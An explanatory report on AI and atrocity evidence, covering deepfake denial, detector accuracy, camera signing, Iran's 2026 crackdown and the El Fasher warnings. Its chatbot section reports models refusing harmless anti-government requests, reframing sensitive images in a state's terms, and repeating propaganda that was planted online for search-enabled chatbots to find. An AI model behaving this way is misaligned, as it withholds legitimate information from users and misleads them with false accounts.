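Denial is much older than generative AI. Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, dismissed an Amnesty International report in 2017 by saying "You can forge anything these days". That year Spain's foreign minister called pictures of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos". Alimardani and Rigot also describe denial as an old strategy. During the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, Ethiopia cut off communications, and a Tigrayan human rights defender told them that her opponents edited pictures to discredit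 her. Schiff and colleagues' tests of plain denials also suggest that mentioning deepfakes may add little to a denial.

AI lets more people undermine evidence of killings, and with less effort. Ethiopia's government needed control of the telephone network to keep evidence from getting out. The people who added a leg to the Al Shifa photograph needed only an image generator and a social media account, and those who called the Minab graves fake didn't need the generator.

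Another reply is that fact-checkers can work quickly. Eurovision News Spotlight confirmed three of the mortuary videos within days after they appeared on 14 January. By the end of that month, few informed people other than the government's supporters could have doubted that the bodies at Kahrizak were real. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI has made the truth impossible to establish, but it does not refute the narrower claim that a delay can be harmful.

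The harm done by a false claim of fakery depends on whether the killing is still going on. The people photographed at Kahrizak were already dead when the first video circulated, so doubt about the pictures could not have caused their deaths, although it could have weakened pressure on the government to stop. During a siege or a series of village massacres, a three-day delay could allow more killings. An official who needs to be more than half sure before acting would do nothing at 31 percent and act at 87 percent, so there would be no response during verification. Nobody has measured how often a false claim of fakery has delayed an actual response. Officials may also have other reasons to wait, and the claim then gives them an excuse.

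Doubt can also stop people from protecting themselves. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing the civilian deaths until they saw the damage themselves. People in Tehran also distrusted Israel's evacuation notices, some of which were vague, inaccurate, or sent in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated at the same time. Decades of official lying caused most of the distrust, but the forgeries gave residents another reason to ignore a warning that might have been real.

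## AI detectors and authenticated recordings

Two technologies can help investigators decide sooner whether to trust a recording. A detector examines a file for signs that AI made or altered it. With authenticated capture, the camera adds a digital signature to the file when it records, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. Detectors can be run on any file but make many mistakes, especially on blurred, repeatedly copied footage from wars. Signatures are much harder to fake, but most people who film atrocities don't have a device that makes them.

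### How detectors look for traces of AI

Most detectors are machine-learning programs that developers train on real and generated pictures. Many image generators enlarge a small version of the picture, which leaves faint, regular patterns in the finest detail, according to *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026). Some detectors look for these patterns. Others compare successive video frames for unnatural motion, or check whether the scene makes sense by using a language model that can interpret images.

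Social media platforms compress posted videos by discarding fine detail that viewers barely notice, which also removes the traces left by AI generators. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reality Perception Gap*, using 10,000 real and fake videos, some of them showing war. They simulated reposting with compression settings taken from real uploads to six platforms. After five rounds of compression, the AUC of WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine detail, fell from 0.93 to close to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

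New generators leave different traces, so detectors go out of date. Skyra-RL, a detector that uses a language model, scored an AUC of 0.74 on an existing test but 0.63 on Liu and colleagues' newer fakes, even before compression.

Ordinary camera faults can also lead a detector to flag real videos as AI-generated. D3, a detector that compares frames, wrongly flagged real videos 39 percentage points more often when they had flaws such as autofocus that keeps readjusting or grain from poor light. A phone video filmed at night by someone running away is likely to have both.

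### Accuracy on material from the internet

Liu and colleagues set each of 18 detectors to flag no more than 1 percent of real videos. At that setting, the best one, WaveRep, caught 14 percent of the fakes. If a newsroom received 1,000 clips from a war, 50 of them fake, WaveRep would catch about seven fakes and wrongly flag nine or ten real clips. D3, at its normal setting, would catch 37 fakes but wrongly flag more than 400 real clips. People also did badly when 225 volunteers, including 13 AI specialists, judged 22 of the videos. They were right 55 percent of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students.

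Detectors also did poorly on fakes that had circulated online. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos of political subjects, mostly American, from social media. The best academic and government detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) reports that open-source detectors' AUC was 45 to 50 percent lower on another collection, from 2024, than in earlier tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on that collection.

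The most relevant test for atrocity evidence comes from NewsGuard. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) gave five commercial tools 15 authentic photos related to the war in Iran. They also made two AI-edited versions of each photo. One improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the photo's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to be sinking.

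| Tool | Real photos labelled AI | Lightly retouched photos labelled AI | Photos with changed meaning labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The fifth tool, Hive, also passed all the real photos, while ScamAI, which advertises 95.3 percent accuracy, wrongly rejected six. Fifteen photos are too few to rank the tools, and NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each. But none of the four in the table reliably distinguished a brightened photo from one edited to change its meaning. The tools that flagged most of the serious alterations also flagged most of the harmless ones.

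The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools. Overall, the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photos. They did best on audio, and two of the seven that could analyse it identified AI voices even after heavy alteration.

### WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

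The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023, lets journalists and human rights groups send suspicious material to forensic specialists. These specialists have better tools than the public, but in 36 percent of the cases WITNESS analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result. The reasons included heavy compression and unsuitable training data.

*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes problems with AI detectors in practice. Many detectors analyse faces, so they are little use for explosions, fires or night-time operations. Audio detectors struggled with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because their training data did not include them. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a tool flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle. Human experts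 recognised these changes as ordinary editing.

Experts can also disagree about whether a video is fake. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. It was a recording of a security camera's screen, so it lacked the original file's data and much of its detail. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that some of the force's tools and experts found signs of AI, while BBC Verify and the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. Other sources had already confirmed the strike and its civilian victims.

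A recording can be fake even if a detector finds nothing, because the traces of AI may have disappeared or the fake may involve no AI, such as an impersonator on a leaked call. Wojciak and anlen say that proving authenticity is much harder than finding manipulation, and that the mislabelling of real material as AI is rising even faster than manipulation.

### Fake forensic evidence

People who want to dismiss a real picture can now present what looks like a scientific test. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari, a photojournalist working for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet, photographed the victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heat maps" of the photos and answers from two chatbots, and concluded that they were "very likely all AI-generated images".

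In real forensic work, a heat map colours the parts of an image that a program flags as irregular. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed these heat maps to two specialists. One said they did not identify any meaningful flaws. The other, İlke Demir, believed the heat maps themselves were AI-generated and pointed to a meaningless legend that read "Low / High / Map". Kouchari posted his unedited originals but wrote that he did not expect them to convince his accusers. Better evidence came from a second photographer, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

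Genuine methods can mislead too. Error level analysis involves resaving a picture and looking for areas that compress differently from the rest. In March 2026 an account calling itself a research institute used it to declare a New York Times photograph of a Tehran crowd "fabricated", in a thread that had more than 600,000 views. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the result reflected the screenshot's compression rather than the original photograph's.

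Commercial detectors can produce false accusations even when used correctly. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that he was dead. Hive's detector gave the video a 96.9 percent chance of being AI-generated, apparently because of a filter or light edit, and users cited the score as proof of his death. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real.

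The retouched portraits of Iranian women prisoners show why asking whether an image involves AI is often the wrong question. On 21 April 2026 Donald Trump posted a collage of eight of the portraits and asked Iran's leaders to release the women. The post he shared claimed that all eight faced hanging, but Alimardani found a confirmed death sentence for only one. Iran's judiciary called the claim fake news, and an Iranian embassy mocked it with images of eight AI-generated women. The prisoners were real, and human rights groups had recorded their cases. A detector would have been correct to flag the portraits as altered by AI, but a viewer could easily have concluded from the flag that the women did not exist.

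### How a camera signs a photograph

The main standard for authenticated recordings is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. Some recent cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon support it, as does Google's Pixel 10 phone. A signed photograph goes through these steps:

1. The camera takes the picture and calculates its hash.
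2. It writes a record called a manifest, which contains the hash and details such as the time, the device and sometimes the location.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that the device should never reveal.
4. If someone crops or brightens the picture, editing software that supports the standard logs the change in a new manifest with a new hash, and signs that too.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

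The signature works because making one and checking one need different keys:

signature = sign(private key, manifest)

check(public key, manifest, signature) = valid or invalid

Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one that passes. A valid signature therefore proves which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the scene was real, because a photographer can stage a massacre with actors or point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake.

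The details in the manifest may also be false. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software or extract the signing key. An attacker could then sign an AI-generated picture and state in the manifest that a camera took it. Modern phones are safer because they can detect some tampering, and the newest version of C2PA grades signers by how secure their devices are.

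A correct manifest can mislead as well. An attacker can use an AI tool to remove a pebble from a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI edited the picture, and a website that displays only "AI-modified" will make the photograph look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the original and the area that changed.

### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching program can read. Google's SynthID adds one to the output of Google's own AI tools. According to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a SynthID check confirmed that Google's AI had made a picture from Iran's embassy in Austria of a bloody schoolbag.

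SynthID also flagged the picture of the fire near Erbil airport, a real fire that AI had only enlarged. The watermark shows that Google's AI processed a file, but not how much the AI changed it. A missing watermark proves very little, because other companies' tools may not use SynthID, people can run open-source generators that add no watermark, and researchers have removed watermarks with almost no loss of quality.

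Many social media platforms remove C2PA data when users upload a file, according to Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*. If the picture also has an identification number hidden in a watermark, a program can use that number to find a stored copy of the data. California's AI Transparency Act is due to require large platforms to preserve such data from January 2027, where technically feasible.

### Why a trusted supplier is not enough

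Newsrooms have long relied on the reputation of whoever supplies a picture. The Dutch news agency ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW receives about 140,000. Nobody can check them all, so agencies vet a supplier once and then accept its pictures. German courts protect publishers who rely on recognised agencies, unless the publishers have specific reasons for doubt.

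In early 2026 this system carried doctored pictures of Iran into newsrooms across Europe. The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to ANP and to German picture agencies, whose customers included Der Spiegel and the Dutch broadcaster RTL. DW had used SalamPix images too. Each company trusted the one before it, and none of them could know how SalamPix had obtained the pictures. Kaptur reports that an Iranian photographer later admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from.

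After a tip from the Belgian agency Belga exposed the problem, ANP examined the pictures and removed about 1,000 from its database, including any that were genuine. Forensic analysts working for Der Spiegel judged that three of five suspect images were probably AI-generated and found traces of an AI tool in a fourth.

Abaca had also distributed Kouchari's authentic photographs of Niloofar Square, so editors could not tell real images from fakes by their source alone. Rejecting everything from Abaca after the scandal would have meant discarding real evidence of civilian deaths.

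If SalamPix had signed its pictures as an agency, the signatures would have been valid. Signatures from the original cameras would have been more useful, because an editor could have asked why a supposed news photograph lacked one. anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies start requiring C2PA data. Professionals with new cameras could realistically meet that requirement, but a villager with an old phone would be much less likely to.

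### Apps for witnesses

Witnesses without a C2PA camera can use ProofMode, an app from the developers' group Guardian Project. It calculates a hash of each photo or video, records the time, location and other data from the phone, and signs the result. This can show that a file has not changed since the app processed it. The time and location are weaker evidence, because a user can falsify them on the phone.

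Tella, from the non-profit Horizontal, mainly protects the person filming. It encrypts recordings, keeps them out of the phone's gallery and can disguise itself as a calculator. Encryption may keep both the file and the witness safe until someone can verify the recording, though it doesn't make the recording more believable. Alimardani reports that in Iran in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest pictures on them. Some people photographed only the blood on the pavement because they could not risk being seen raising a phone.

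The data that make a recording convincing can also identify the person who made it. An exact time and location may lead police to the window it was filmed from. If the same key signs all of a person's videos, police who link one video to a name can link the rest. Alimardani and Gregory argue that these tools should record how someone made a file, not who made it. Microsoft has released a prototype that offers signers more privacy. Until such protections are common, a witness could give the signed original to a trusted organisation and publish a copy without the data, but the public could not then check the signature.

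### When real evidence has no signature

As signed pictures become more common, viewers may start to treat unsigned ones as false. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a video is genuine, and that no fake carries a valid signature. The effect of finding no signature depends on how many genuine videos from that place have one:

| Genuine videos with a signature | Belief in an unsigned video |
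|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

In a besieged town where almost nobody has a device that signs recordings, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a video is fake. Judging the town's videos by the standard of press photographs from Paris would be a mistake, and a government accused of killings there has an obvious reason to encourage it. Young and colleagues name citizens' recordings of atrocities as a case in which investigators may need other evidence, and they want companies to design their labels so that viewers don't dismiss genuine material for lack of a signature.

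## How states and armed groups hide killings

People who kill civilians can hide the killings by stopping witnesses from recording or keeping footage, cutting communications, removing evidence that gets out, surrounding it with competing claims, and destroying bodies and records. Iran's government did most of these things in January 2026, largely with methods that need no AI.

Protests over the economy began in Iran on 28 December and spread to all 31 provinces, with crowds demanding political change. On the evening of 8 January the authorities cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Killing increased sharply soon afterwards, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered a crackdown "without any restraint". In September the mission concluded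 that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every province. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found many of the violations to be crimes against humanity.

### Stopping people from recording

Besides searching phones at checkpoints, security forces took phones from people they had killed or arrested, and crucial videos and photographs were lost with those phones, according to Amnesty International (2026). Iran International's *Security forces pressure shop owners to hand over CCTV footage* (2026) cites a resident of Isfahan who described agents pressing shops for their security camera recordings. The agents wanted to identify protesters, but some of those recordings may also have been the only footage of a shooting.

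Guards can search phones without AI. AI is more useful to the authorities later, when they look for people the guards didn't stop.

### Face recognition and fear of testifying

Face recognition software finds each face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists. To identify someone, the software compares that person's list with those in a database and returns the closest matches.

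Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, used leaked contracts to show how Iran obtained FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition program, from 2019 onward. An internal document confirms that the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry used it. A licence to search saved pictures and video cost about €80,000 in 2020, and one for live identification with 200 cameras cost about €180,000 in 2021. The software can also map a person's friends and contacts from the people seen with them.

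Searching a whole population for one face produces many wrong matches. If the software mistakes one pair of strangers in a million for the same person, a search of 90 million Iranians would return about 90 strangers as well as the right person. Phone records can shorten that list, since probably only one of the 91 had a phone where and when the picture was taken. Iranians must register their SIM cards, and Biometric Update describes how the authorities combine facial images with location data and identity records. People who were elsewhere can still come under suspicion. In The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026), Iranians say face recognition and location data wrongly identified them during the protests.

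The same article describes long interrogations of suspected protesters in which officers relied on face recognition and phone data. There is no comparable evidence that Iran used face recognition to find the people who filmed the killings, though the same search would work on them. Nima Fatemi, a security researcher whom Abdelilah and Métézeau interviewed, only assumes that FindFace was used in January. Officers also used the simpler method of reviewing footage from street cameras, shops and drones, according to an activist quoted in The Standard's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning the entire country to arrest protesters*.

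The software can search saved video, so a witness who got home safely could still be identified months later, which may discourage people from testifying. In *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Sato (2026), the UN's independent expert on the country, writes that fear of reprisals seemed more widespread than before the protests. Families sent her many names of people killed, detained or missing, but she struggled to get consent to use their accounts. She doesn't say how much of this fear came from surveillance technology and how much from ordinary arrests.

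China has built a comprehensive surveillance system in Xinjiang, where it has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the code of the platform's police app in 2019 and found that some of its rules were simple. For example, the app could prompt an officer to investigate someone for driving a car registered to another person. A state that collects enough data can therefore single out members of a targeted group without advanced AI.

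The platform also treated some links with foreign countries as suspicious. This gave Uyghurs a strong reason to stop talking to relatives abroad, who were among the few people able to tell the outside world about the camps. Xinjiang is a case of mass detention, not mass killing as this field defines it, but the same loss of contact could hide killings.

### Cutting communications

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which can keep local services running while the country is cut off from the global internet. In January the authorities disrupted much of the domestic traffic too. The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks, according to Sato. Afterwards they allowed only selected platforms, and some institutions gave access to foreign services only to people who registered or had security approval.

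Small businesses that depended on online platforms reported losing up to 80 or 90 percent of their revenue. A government that can restore access only for the people and companies it needs may therefore be able to keep restrictions in place for longer.

Satellite internet offered a way around the shutdown, but using it was dangerous. Sato describes reports of jammers on high structures in cities that can disrupt satellite connections over wide areas. Rights groups say people who use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, risk prison or the death penalty. Researchers have also found spyware in apps that claimed to provide Starlink access.

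None of these accounts describes AI as part of the shutdown. Machine learning could help censors recognise disguised traffic on a partly open network, but little traffic is left to sort once they have switched off almost all access.

A shutdown also deprives automated warning systems of data. Middle East Eye's *Iran protests* (2026) reports that by 13 January the Norway-based group Iran Human Rights had verified the deaths of 734 protesters. Eight days later the government acknowledged 3,117 deaths. A model that relied on verified reports would have missed at least three quarters of the official toll just after the worst of the killing, and might have classified the lack of reports as calm.

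### When platforms delete the evidence

Social media companies sometimes unintentionally destroy evidence of crimes. Their software compares new uploads with the digital fingerprints of known terrorist videos and uses classifiers to flag other violent material. It can have trouble distinguishing a fighter's boastful video of an execution from a witness's recording of the same event.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch found that 619 of the 5,396 social media posts its reports had cited since 2007, about 11 percent, were no longer available. The people who posted them may have deleted some of them. The figure leaves out videos that software removed before any investigator saw them, and that loss may be larger.

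Platforms now make more allowance for such material. YouTube permits some graphic footage that has educational or documentary context, although a frightened witness may upload a clip without adding that context. European Union law requires platforms to give users a reason for a removal and a way to challenge it, but an uploader who has since been arrested or killed can't appeal.

In January 2025 Meta said it would focus automated removal on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, and rely more on user reports for the rest. This should spare some war footage. But the videos armed groups make of their own crimes, which are among the most useful evidence, are also the most likely to break rules against promoting violent organisations. Meta removed the official pages of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces under such rules in 2023. Investigators can avoid losing evidence by saving a copy of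 a video as soon as they find it, as the Berkeley Protocol recommends.

### Flooding the audience

Iran's government acknowledged that thousands of people had died but hid who was responsible. State television showed rows of body bags, and the Iranian media expert Nazli Kamouri, quoted by Middle East Eye, believes it did so to frighten people. Of the 3,117 dead the government counted, it described 2,427 as innocent civilians and security personnel killed by "terrorists", and the other 690 as terrorists.

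It then produced witnesses to support this account. Sato received reports from several provinces that families had to pay $5,000 to $7,000 to retrieve a body. The demand seems to have been a way to pressure them into the false declarations of Basij membership. After a two-year-old girl was shot in the head in Neyshabur, state media broadcast an interview in which her father blamed terrorists. Amnesty International reports that a voice off camera tells him what to say and he repeats it word for word.

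Most Iranians were offline, so few people could contradict such broadcasts. Almasi argues that the shutdown left global platforms to state broadcasters, officials and well-funded monarchist networks abroad. Both the government and media linked to monarchists spread AI-made pictures, but most of the denial came from people speaking on television under their own names.

Automated propaganda is better documented outside efforts to hide killings. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages, publishes millions of articles a year. Few people read them, but chatbots that search the web can find them. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found a rate of about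 5 percent. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when there is little reliable information on a subject.

That conclusion is less reassuring for atrocity warning than it may sound, because in the first days of a massacre in a district without communications, the perpetrators' denial may be almost the only detailed account online.

### Chatbots that refuse or repeat the official line

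Some chatbots follow a government's line because of how their developers trained them. Chinese chatbots have generally refused to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In January 2025 NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian forces massacred civilians in 2022. DeepSeek replied by stating the Chinese government's position of not commenting without conclusive evidence.

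*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested such refusals more systematically. Chinese-developed models refused 42 percent of anti-government requests even when the request had little potential to mobilise anyone. They refused far more often when a user asked for help organising people, even for a lawful and peaceful activity that supported the government. When the models were asked to classify requests instead of answering them, the three that completed the task correctly recognised 95.2 percent of the criticism as having little potential to mobilise anyone. The refusals therefore don't seem to happen because the models misunderstand the request.

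When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a subtler problem: models that interpret images may describe a politically sensitive picture in terms that match the state's view instead of refusing to describe it. The study also cites earlier work that found censorship in the DeepSeek-R1 model itself, not only in the company's online service. A human rights group that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers to protect its sources would therefore still face censorship.

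Both studies cover political material in general, so they don't measure how often a model's output denies a particular massacre. An investigator could test for this by asking models from different developers about well-documented killings in several countries and comparing the answers.

### Destroying bodies and records

Iranian authorities pressured relatives to bury the dead at night with security forces present. A medical worker told Amnesty International that security forces in Mashhad had carried out mass burials without telling the families. *Lights out, then gunfire* (Kimiaee, 2026) quotes a source who described about 400 people buried together in the same city. Amnesty's account supports the claim of mass burials, but not the number.

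Sato received reports that hospital staff recorded gunshot wounds under other diagnoses, and that doctors had to issue death certificates and release bodies without a post-mortem. Security forces also reportedly seized large numbers of patient files. These methods are harder to detect from outside than the disposal of bodies that satellites recorded in El Fasher, and they can mislead later investigators who trust official records. No published account suggests that AI played a part.

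### How many people were killed in Iran

The death toll is still disputed. Hospital doctors, human rights groups, the government and opposition media have all published or supplied figures.

Sato estimated in mid-January that at least 5,000 civilians had died. She also said she had heard from doctors that the number could be 20,000 or more, according to ABC Australia's *UN representative says Iran’s death toll is rising*. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) separates deaths it has confirmed from those it is still checking. Its January figures match those in *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), and Sato cites its February count. *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* gives Iran Human Rights' own count from mid-January. The government later published a list of names, which Sara Hossain, chair of the UN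 mission, discussed in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117 |
| Iranian government, list of names | By September | 3,038 |
| Iran Human Rights | Mid-January | At least 3,428 protesters |
| Sato, own estimate | Mid-January | At least 5,000 civilians |
| Sato, citing doctors | 22 January | Possibly 20,000 or more civilians |
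| HRANA | 28 January | 6,221 confirmed, 17,091 under investigation |
| HRANA | 15 February | 7,015 confirmed, 11,744 under review |
| Iran International | April | More than 36,500 protesters |

HRANA's confirmed count is the best-supported minimum and is more than twice the official toll. The cases under review should not simply be added to it, because their number fell by 5,347 between the two dates while confirmed deaths rose by only 794. Many of the dropped cases were probably duplicates or reports that HRANA couldn't confirm.

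The highest estimates may be right, but the evidence for them is much weaker. A doctor who accurately describes one overwhelmed hospital may still have no good way to estimate the national total. Iran International opposes the government, and its article gives no list or method for its figure of 36,500. In September Hossain said the real number might be "significantly higher" than the government's list, but the mission had still not given its own total.

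Ordinary statistics could narrow the range if researchers compared two lists of names:

estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both lists

The larger a group is, the fewer names two independent lists of its members will share. Suppose HRANA has a name for each of its 7,015 confirmed deaths. If 2,500 of those names were also among the government's 3,038, the estimated death toll would be about 8,500. If only 1,500 were on both lists, it would be about 14,200.

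Researchers can estimate total deaths from the overlap between separate lists of victims, but the lists are unlikely to be fully independent. Deaths will be missing from every list when families are too frightened to speak to anyone, which makes the estimate too low. Families who report a death to only one side make it too high. Researchers usually compare three or more lists to allow for such patterns. Machine learning could help match different spellings of the same name, since missed matches would inflate the total.

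### What a shutdown reveals

An internet shutdown hides killings, but it can also be a sign that they are about to start. Middle East Eye reported that when the connection failed on 8 January, many Iranians expected shooting to follow, because they had seen that happen in earlier protests. In 2019, Iranian security forces killed hundreds of people during a near-total shutdown.

An internet shutdown is, however, a very imprecise general alarm. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and some governments cut the internet to stop cheating in school exams. About 2.35 new mass killings begin each year, so even if a different shutdown preceded each one, fewer than 1 percent of shutdowns would be correct alarms. A nationwide shutdown during mass protests, in a country whose forces have shot protesters before, is much stronger evidence.

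It also leaves almost no time to act. The UN mission publicly raised the alarm on 10 January, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). The two deadliest days had already passed. There were earlier signs. On 3 January Iran's supreme leader said that "rioters" must "be put in their place", and the Revolutionary Guards in Lorestan declared an end to leniency. By then security forces had killed at least 28 people. An analyst who followed official statements, with or without a language model, would have had five days' notice that the danger was rising, but could not have known its scale.

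People still smuggled videos out of Iran or sent them by satellite, and the UN mission preserved most of the online material it relied on. By September it had interviewed 73 witnesses for its new report. Part of the delay came from the mission's own staff shortages rather than from Iran. During the mandate that ended in early 2026, a UN hiring freeze kept its secretariat at or below 60 percent of full staff, and for five months it had no English–Persian interpreter.

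Some perpetrators publicize their killings. RSF fighters filmed themselves executing people in El Fasher and posted the videos. They may have wanted to boast, or to terrify people in the next town. Investigators can use such videos to identify individual killers.

### Does AI help weak armed groups or strong states?

AI has made propaganda as easy to produce as fabricated images. A militia with a laptop can translate its denials into several languages and write thousands of posts. This is probably the largest gain from AI for weak groups, which once needed a broadcaster or a sympathetic government to reach a foreign audience.

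Surveillance favours states. Many armed groups could afford FindFace, but the software is far less useful without cameras, a register of faces and SIM cards linked to names. Iran's government had all of these before the protests began, and had already used face recognition and drones to enforce rules on women's dress (Al-Monitor, 2025). States that cannot develop such systems can buy them, as Iran did from Russia.

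Armed groups can often hide killings by force, without AI. In February 2024 phone and internet services failed across much of Sudan, and industry sources blamed the Rapid Support Forces, which held the part of Khartoum where the operators had their data centres. A group that controls the roads out of a town can also search every phone. It needs AI mainly to find people who have already escaped, and it might not have to build its own database to do so. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they gained control of biometric records that foreign donors had helped to create.

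## The warnings before the El Fasher massacre

The worst killing in El Fasher came more than two years after the first clear signs of danger, compared with days in Iran. The Yale lab identified the city as a likely target in July 2023, and the RSF captured it on 26 October 2025. Much of the public record of the warnings comes from the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, who gave evidence to British MPs in June 2026. He says he drew on messages, meeting notes and phone records. But he took part in the events and accuses the British government of serious failures. Official documents and other witnesses support parts of his account and contradict others.

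### 2023: West Darfur and the first warning

War between Sudan's army and the RSF began in April 2023. That spring and summer the RSF systematically killed Masalit civilians in West Darfur, especially around its capital, El Geneina. The lab, which then worked for a US State Department programme, mapped the arson attacks. Raymond says they were moving towards El Fasher and the camps near it, where as many as 1.5 million people, mostly Fur and Zaghawa, had taken refuge. The lab expected the RSF to besiege the city, capture it and then kill people because of their ethnicity. It did not expect an advance before the dry season, which left about four months to prepare.

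The lab first warned the US government. In July 2023 it also took part in a private briefing for members of the UN Security Council. British diplomats asked Raymond, a former adviser to UN peacekeepers in South Sudan, what could prevent a massacre. He proposed sending a rapid-reaction brigade from South Sudan under a new mandate, because recruiting new troops would take too long. He acknowledged that the brigade would need aircraft, field hospitals and an agreement with Sudan's government. He also acknowledged that the Council would probably refuse, and it did not send a force.

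By November 2023 the lab considered an assault imminent. El Fasher was then the only state capital in Darfur that the RSF did not hold, but the RSF took another 23 months to capture it. The lab correctly predicted the place and the victims but could not predict the date.

### 2024: the siege and a brief pause

On 16 April 2024 the lab reported arson attacks on nine villages west of El Fasher and declared that the siege had begun. Amnesty International and the UN human rights office date the siege from May. By the time the RSF closed its earthen wall around the city, the lab had published nearly 70 reports. Raymond says the lab also briefed British officials privately more than two dozen times from July 2023 onward.

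At a parliamentary hearing transcribed in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026), Raymond described one of these meetings, held on 15 May 2024. The lab was using commercial data to follow phones that had been inside RSF headquarters in Darfur. One travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in four hours, when there was no commercial flight and no aircraft appeared on tracking systems. He inferred that a military aircraft had probably carried it. The phone data are good evidence of contact between the RSF and people in the UAE, but they do not prove that the UAE supplied weapons, which it denies doing.

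According to Raymond, officials asked him to publish the data because the UAE was threatening Britain with consequences if it spoke out. The lab declined because publishing the data would have meant losing a way to predict attacks. Instead, it published evidence about weapons linked to the UAE.

In June 2024 the Security Council passed Resolution 2736, which Britain had drafted. It called for de-escalation in El Fasher and asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on protecting civilians. Raymond calls the resolution the most substantive step anyone took. He says a confidential source told the lab that the UAE had ordered the RSF to halt, and that satellite images showed RSF vehicles stopping at the same time. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, then fled. The RSF attacked again once it became clear that nobody would enforce the resolution.

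If this is right, diplomatic pressure saved many lives. The timing fits, but the explanation depends on one anonymous source, and the RSF could have stopped for military reasons. Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, which works to prevent identity-based violence, told the same hearing that Britain had lost momentum because of its general election that summer. Andrew Mitchell, then a Foreign Office minister, had asked her and a colleague whom he should call about Sudan. They sent him a list just as the government announced the election, and campaign rules limited what he could do.

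The Secretary-General concluded that a protection force was not feasible. A British minister later explained in Westminster Brief's *Darfur* (2026) that this was partly because there was no peace to keep. In November 2024, Russia vetoed a further Security Council resolution on protecting civilians, which the other 14 members supported.
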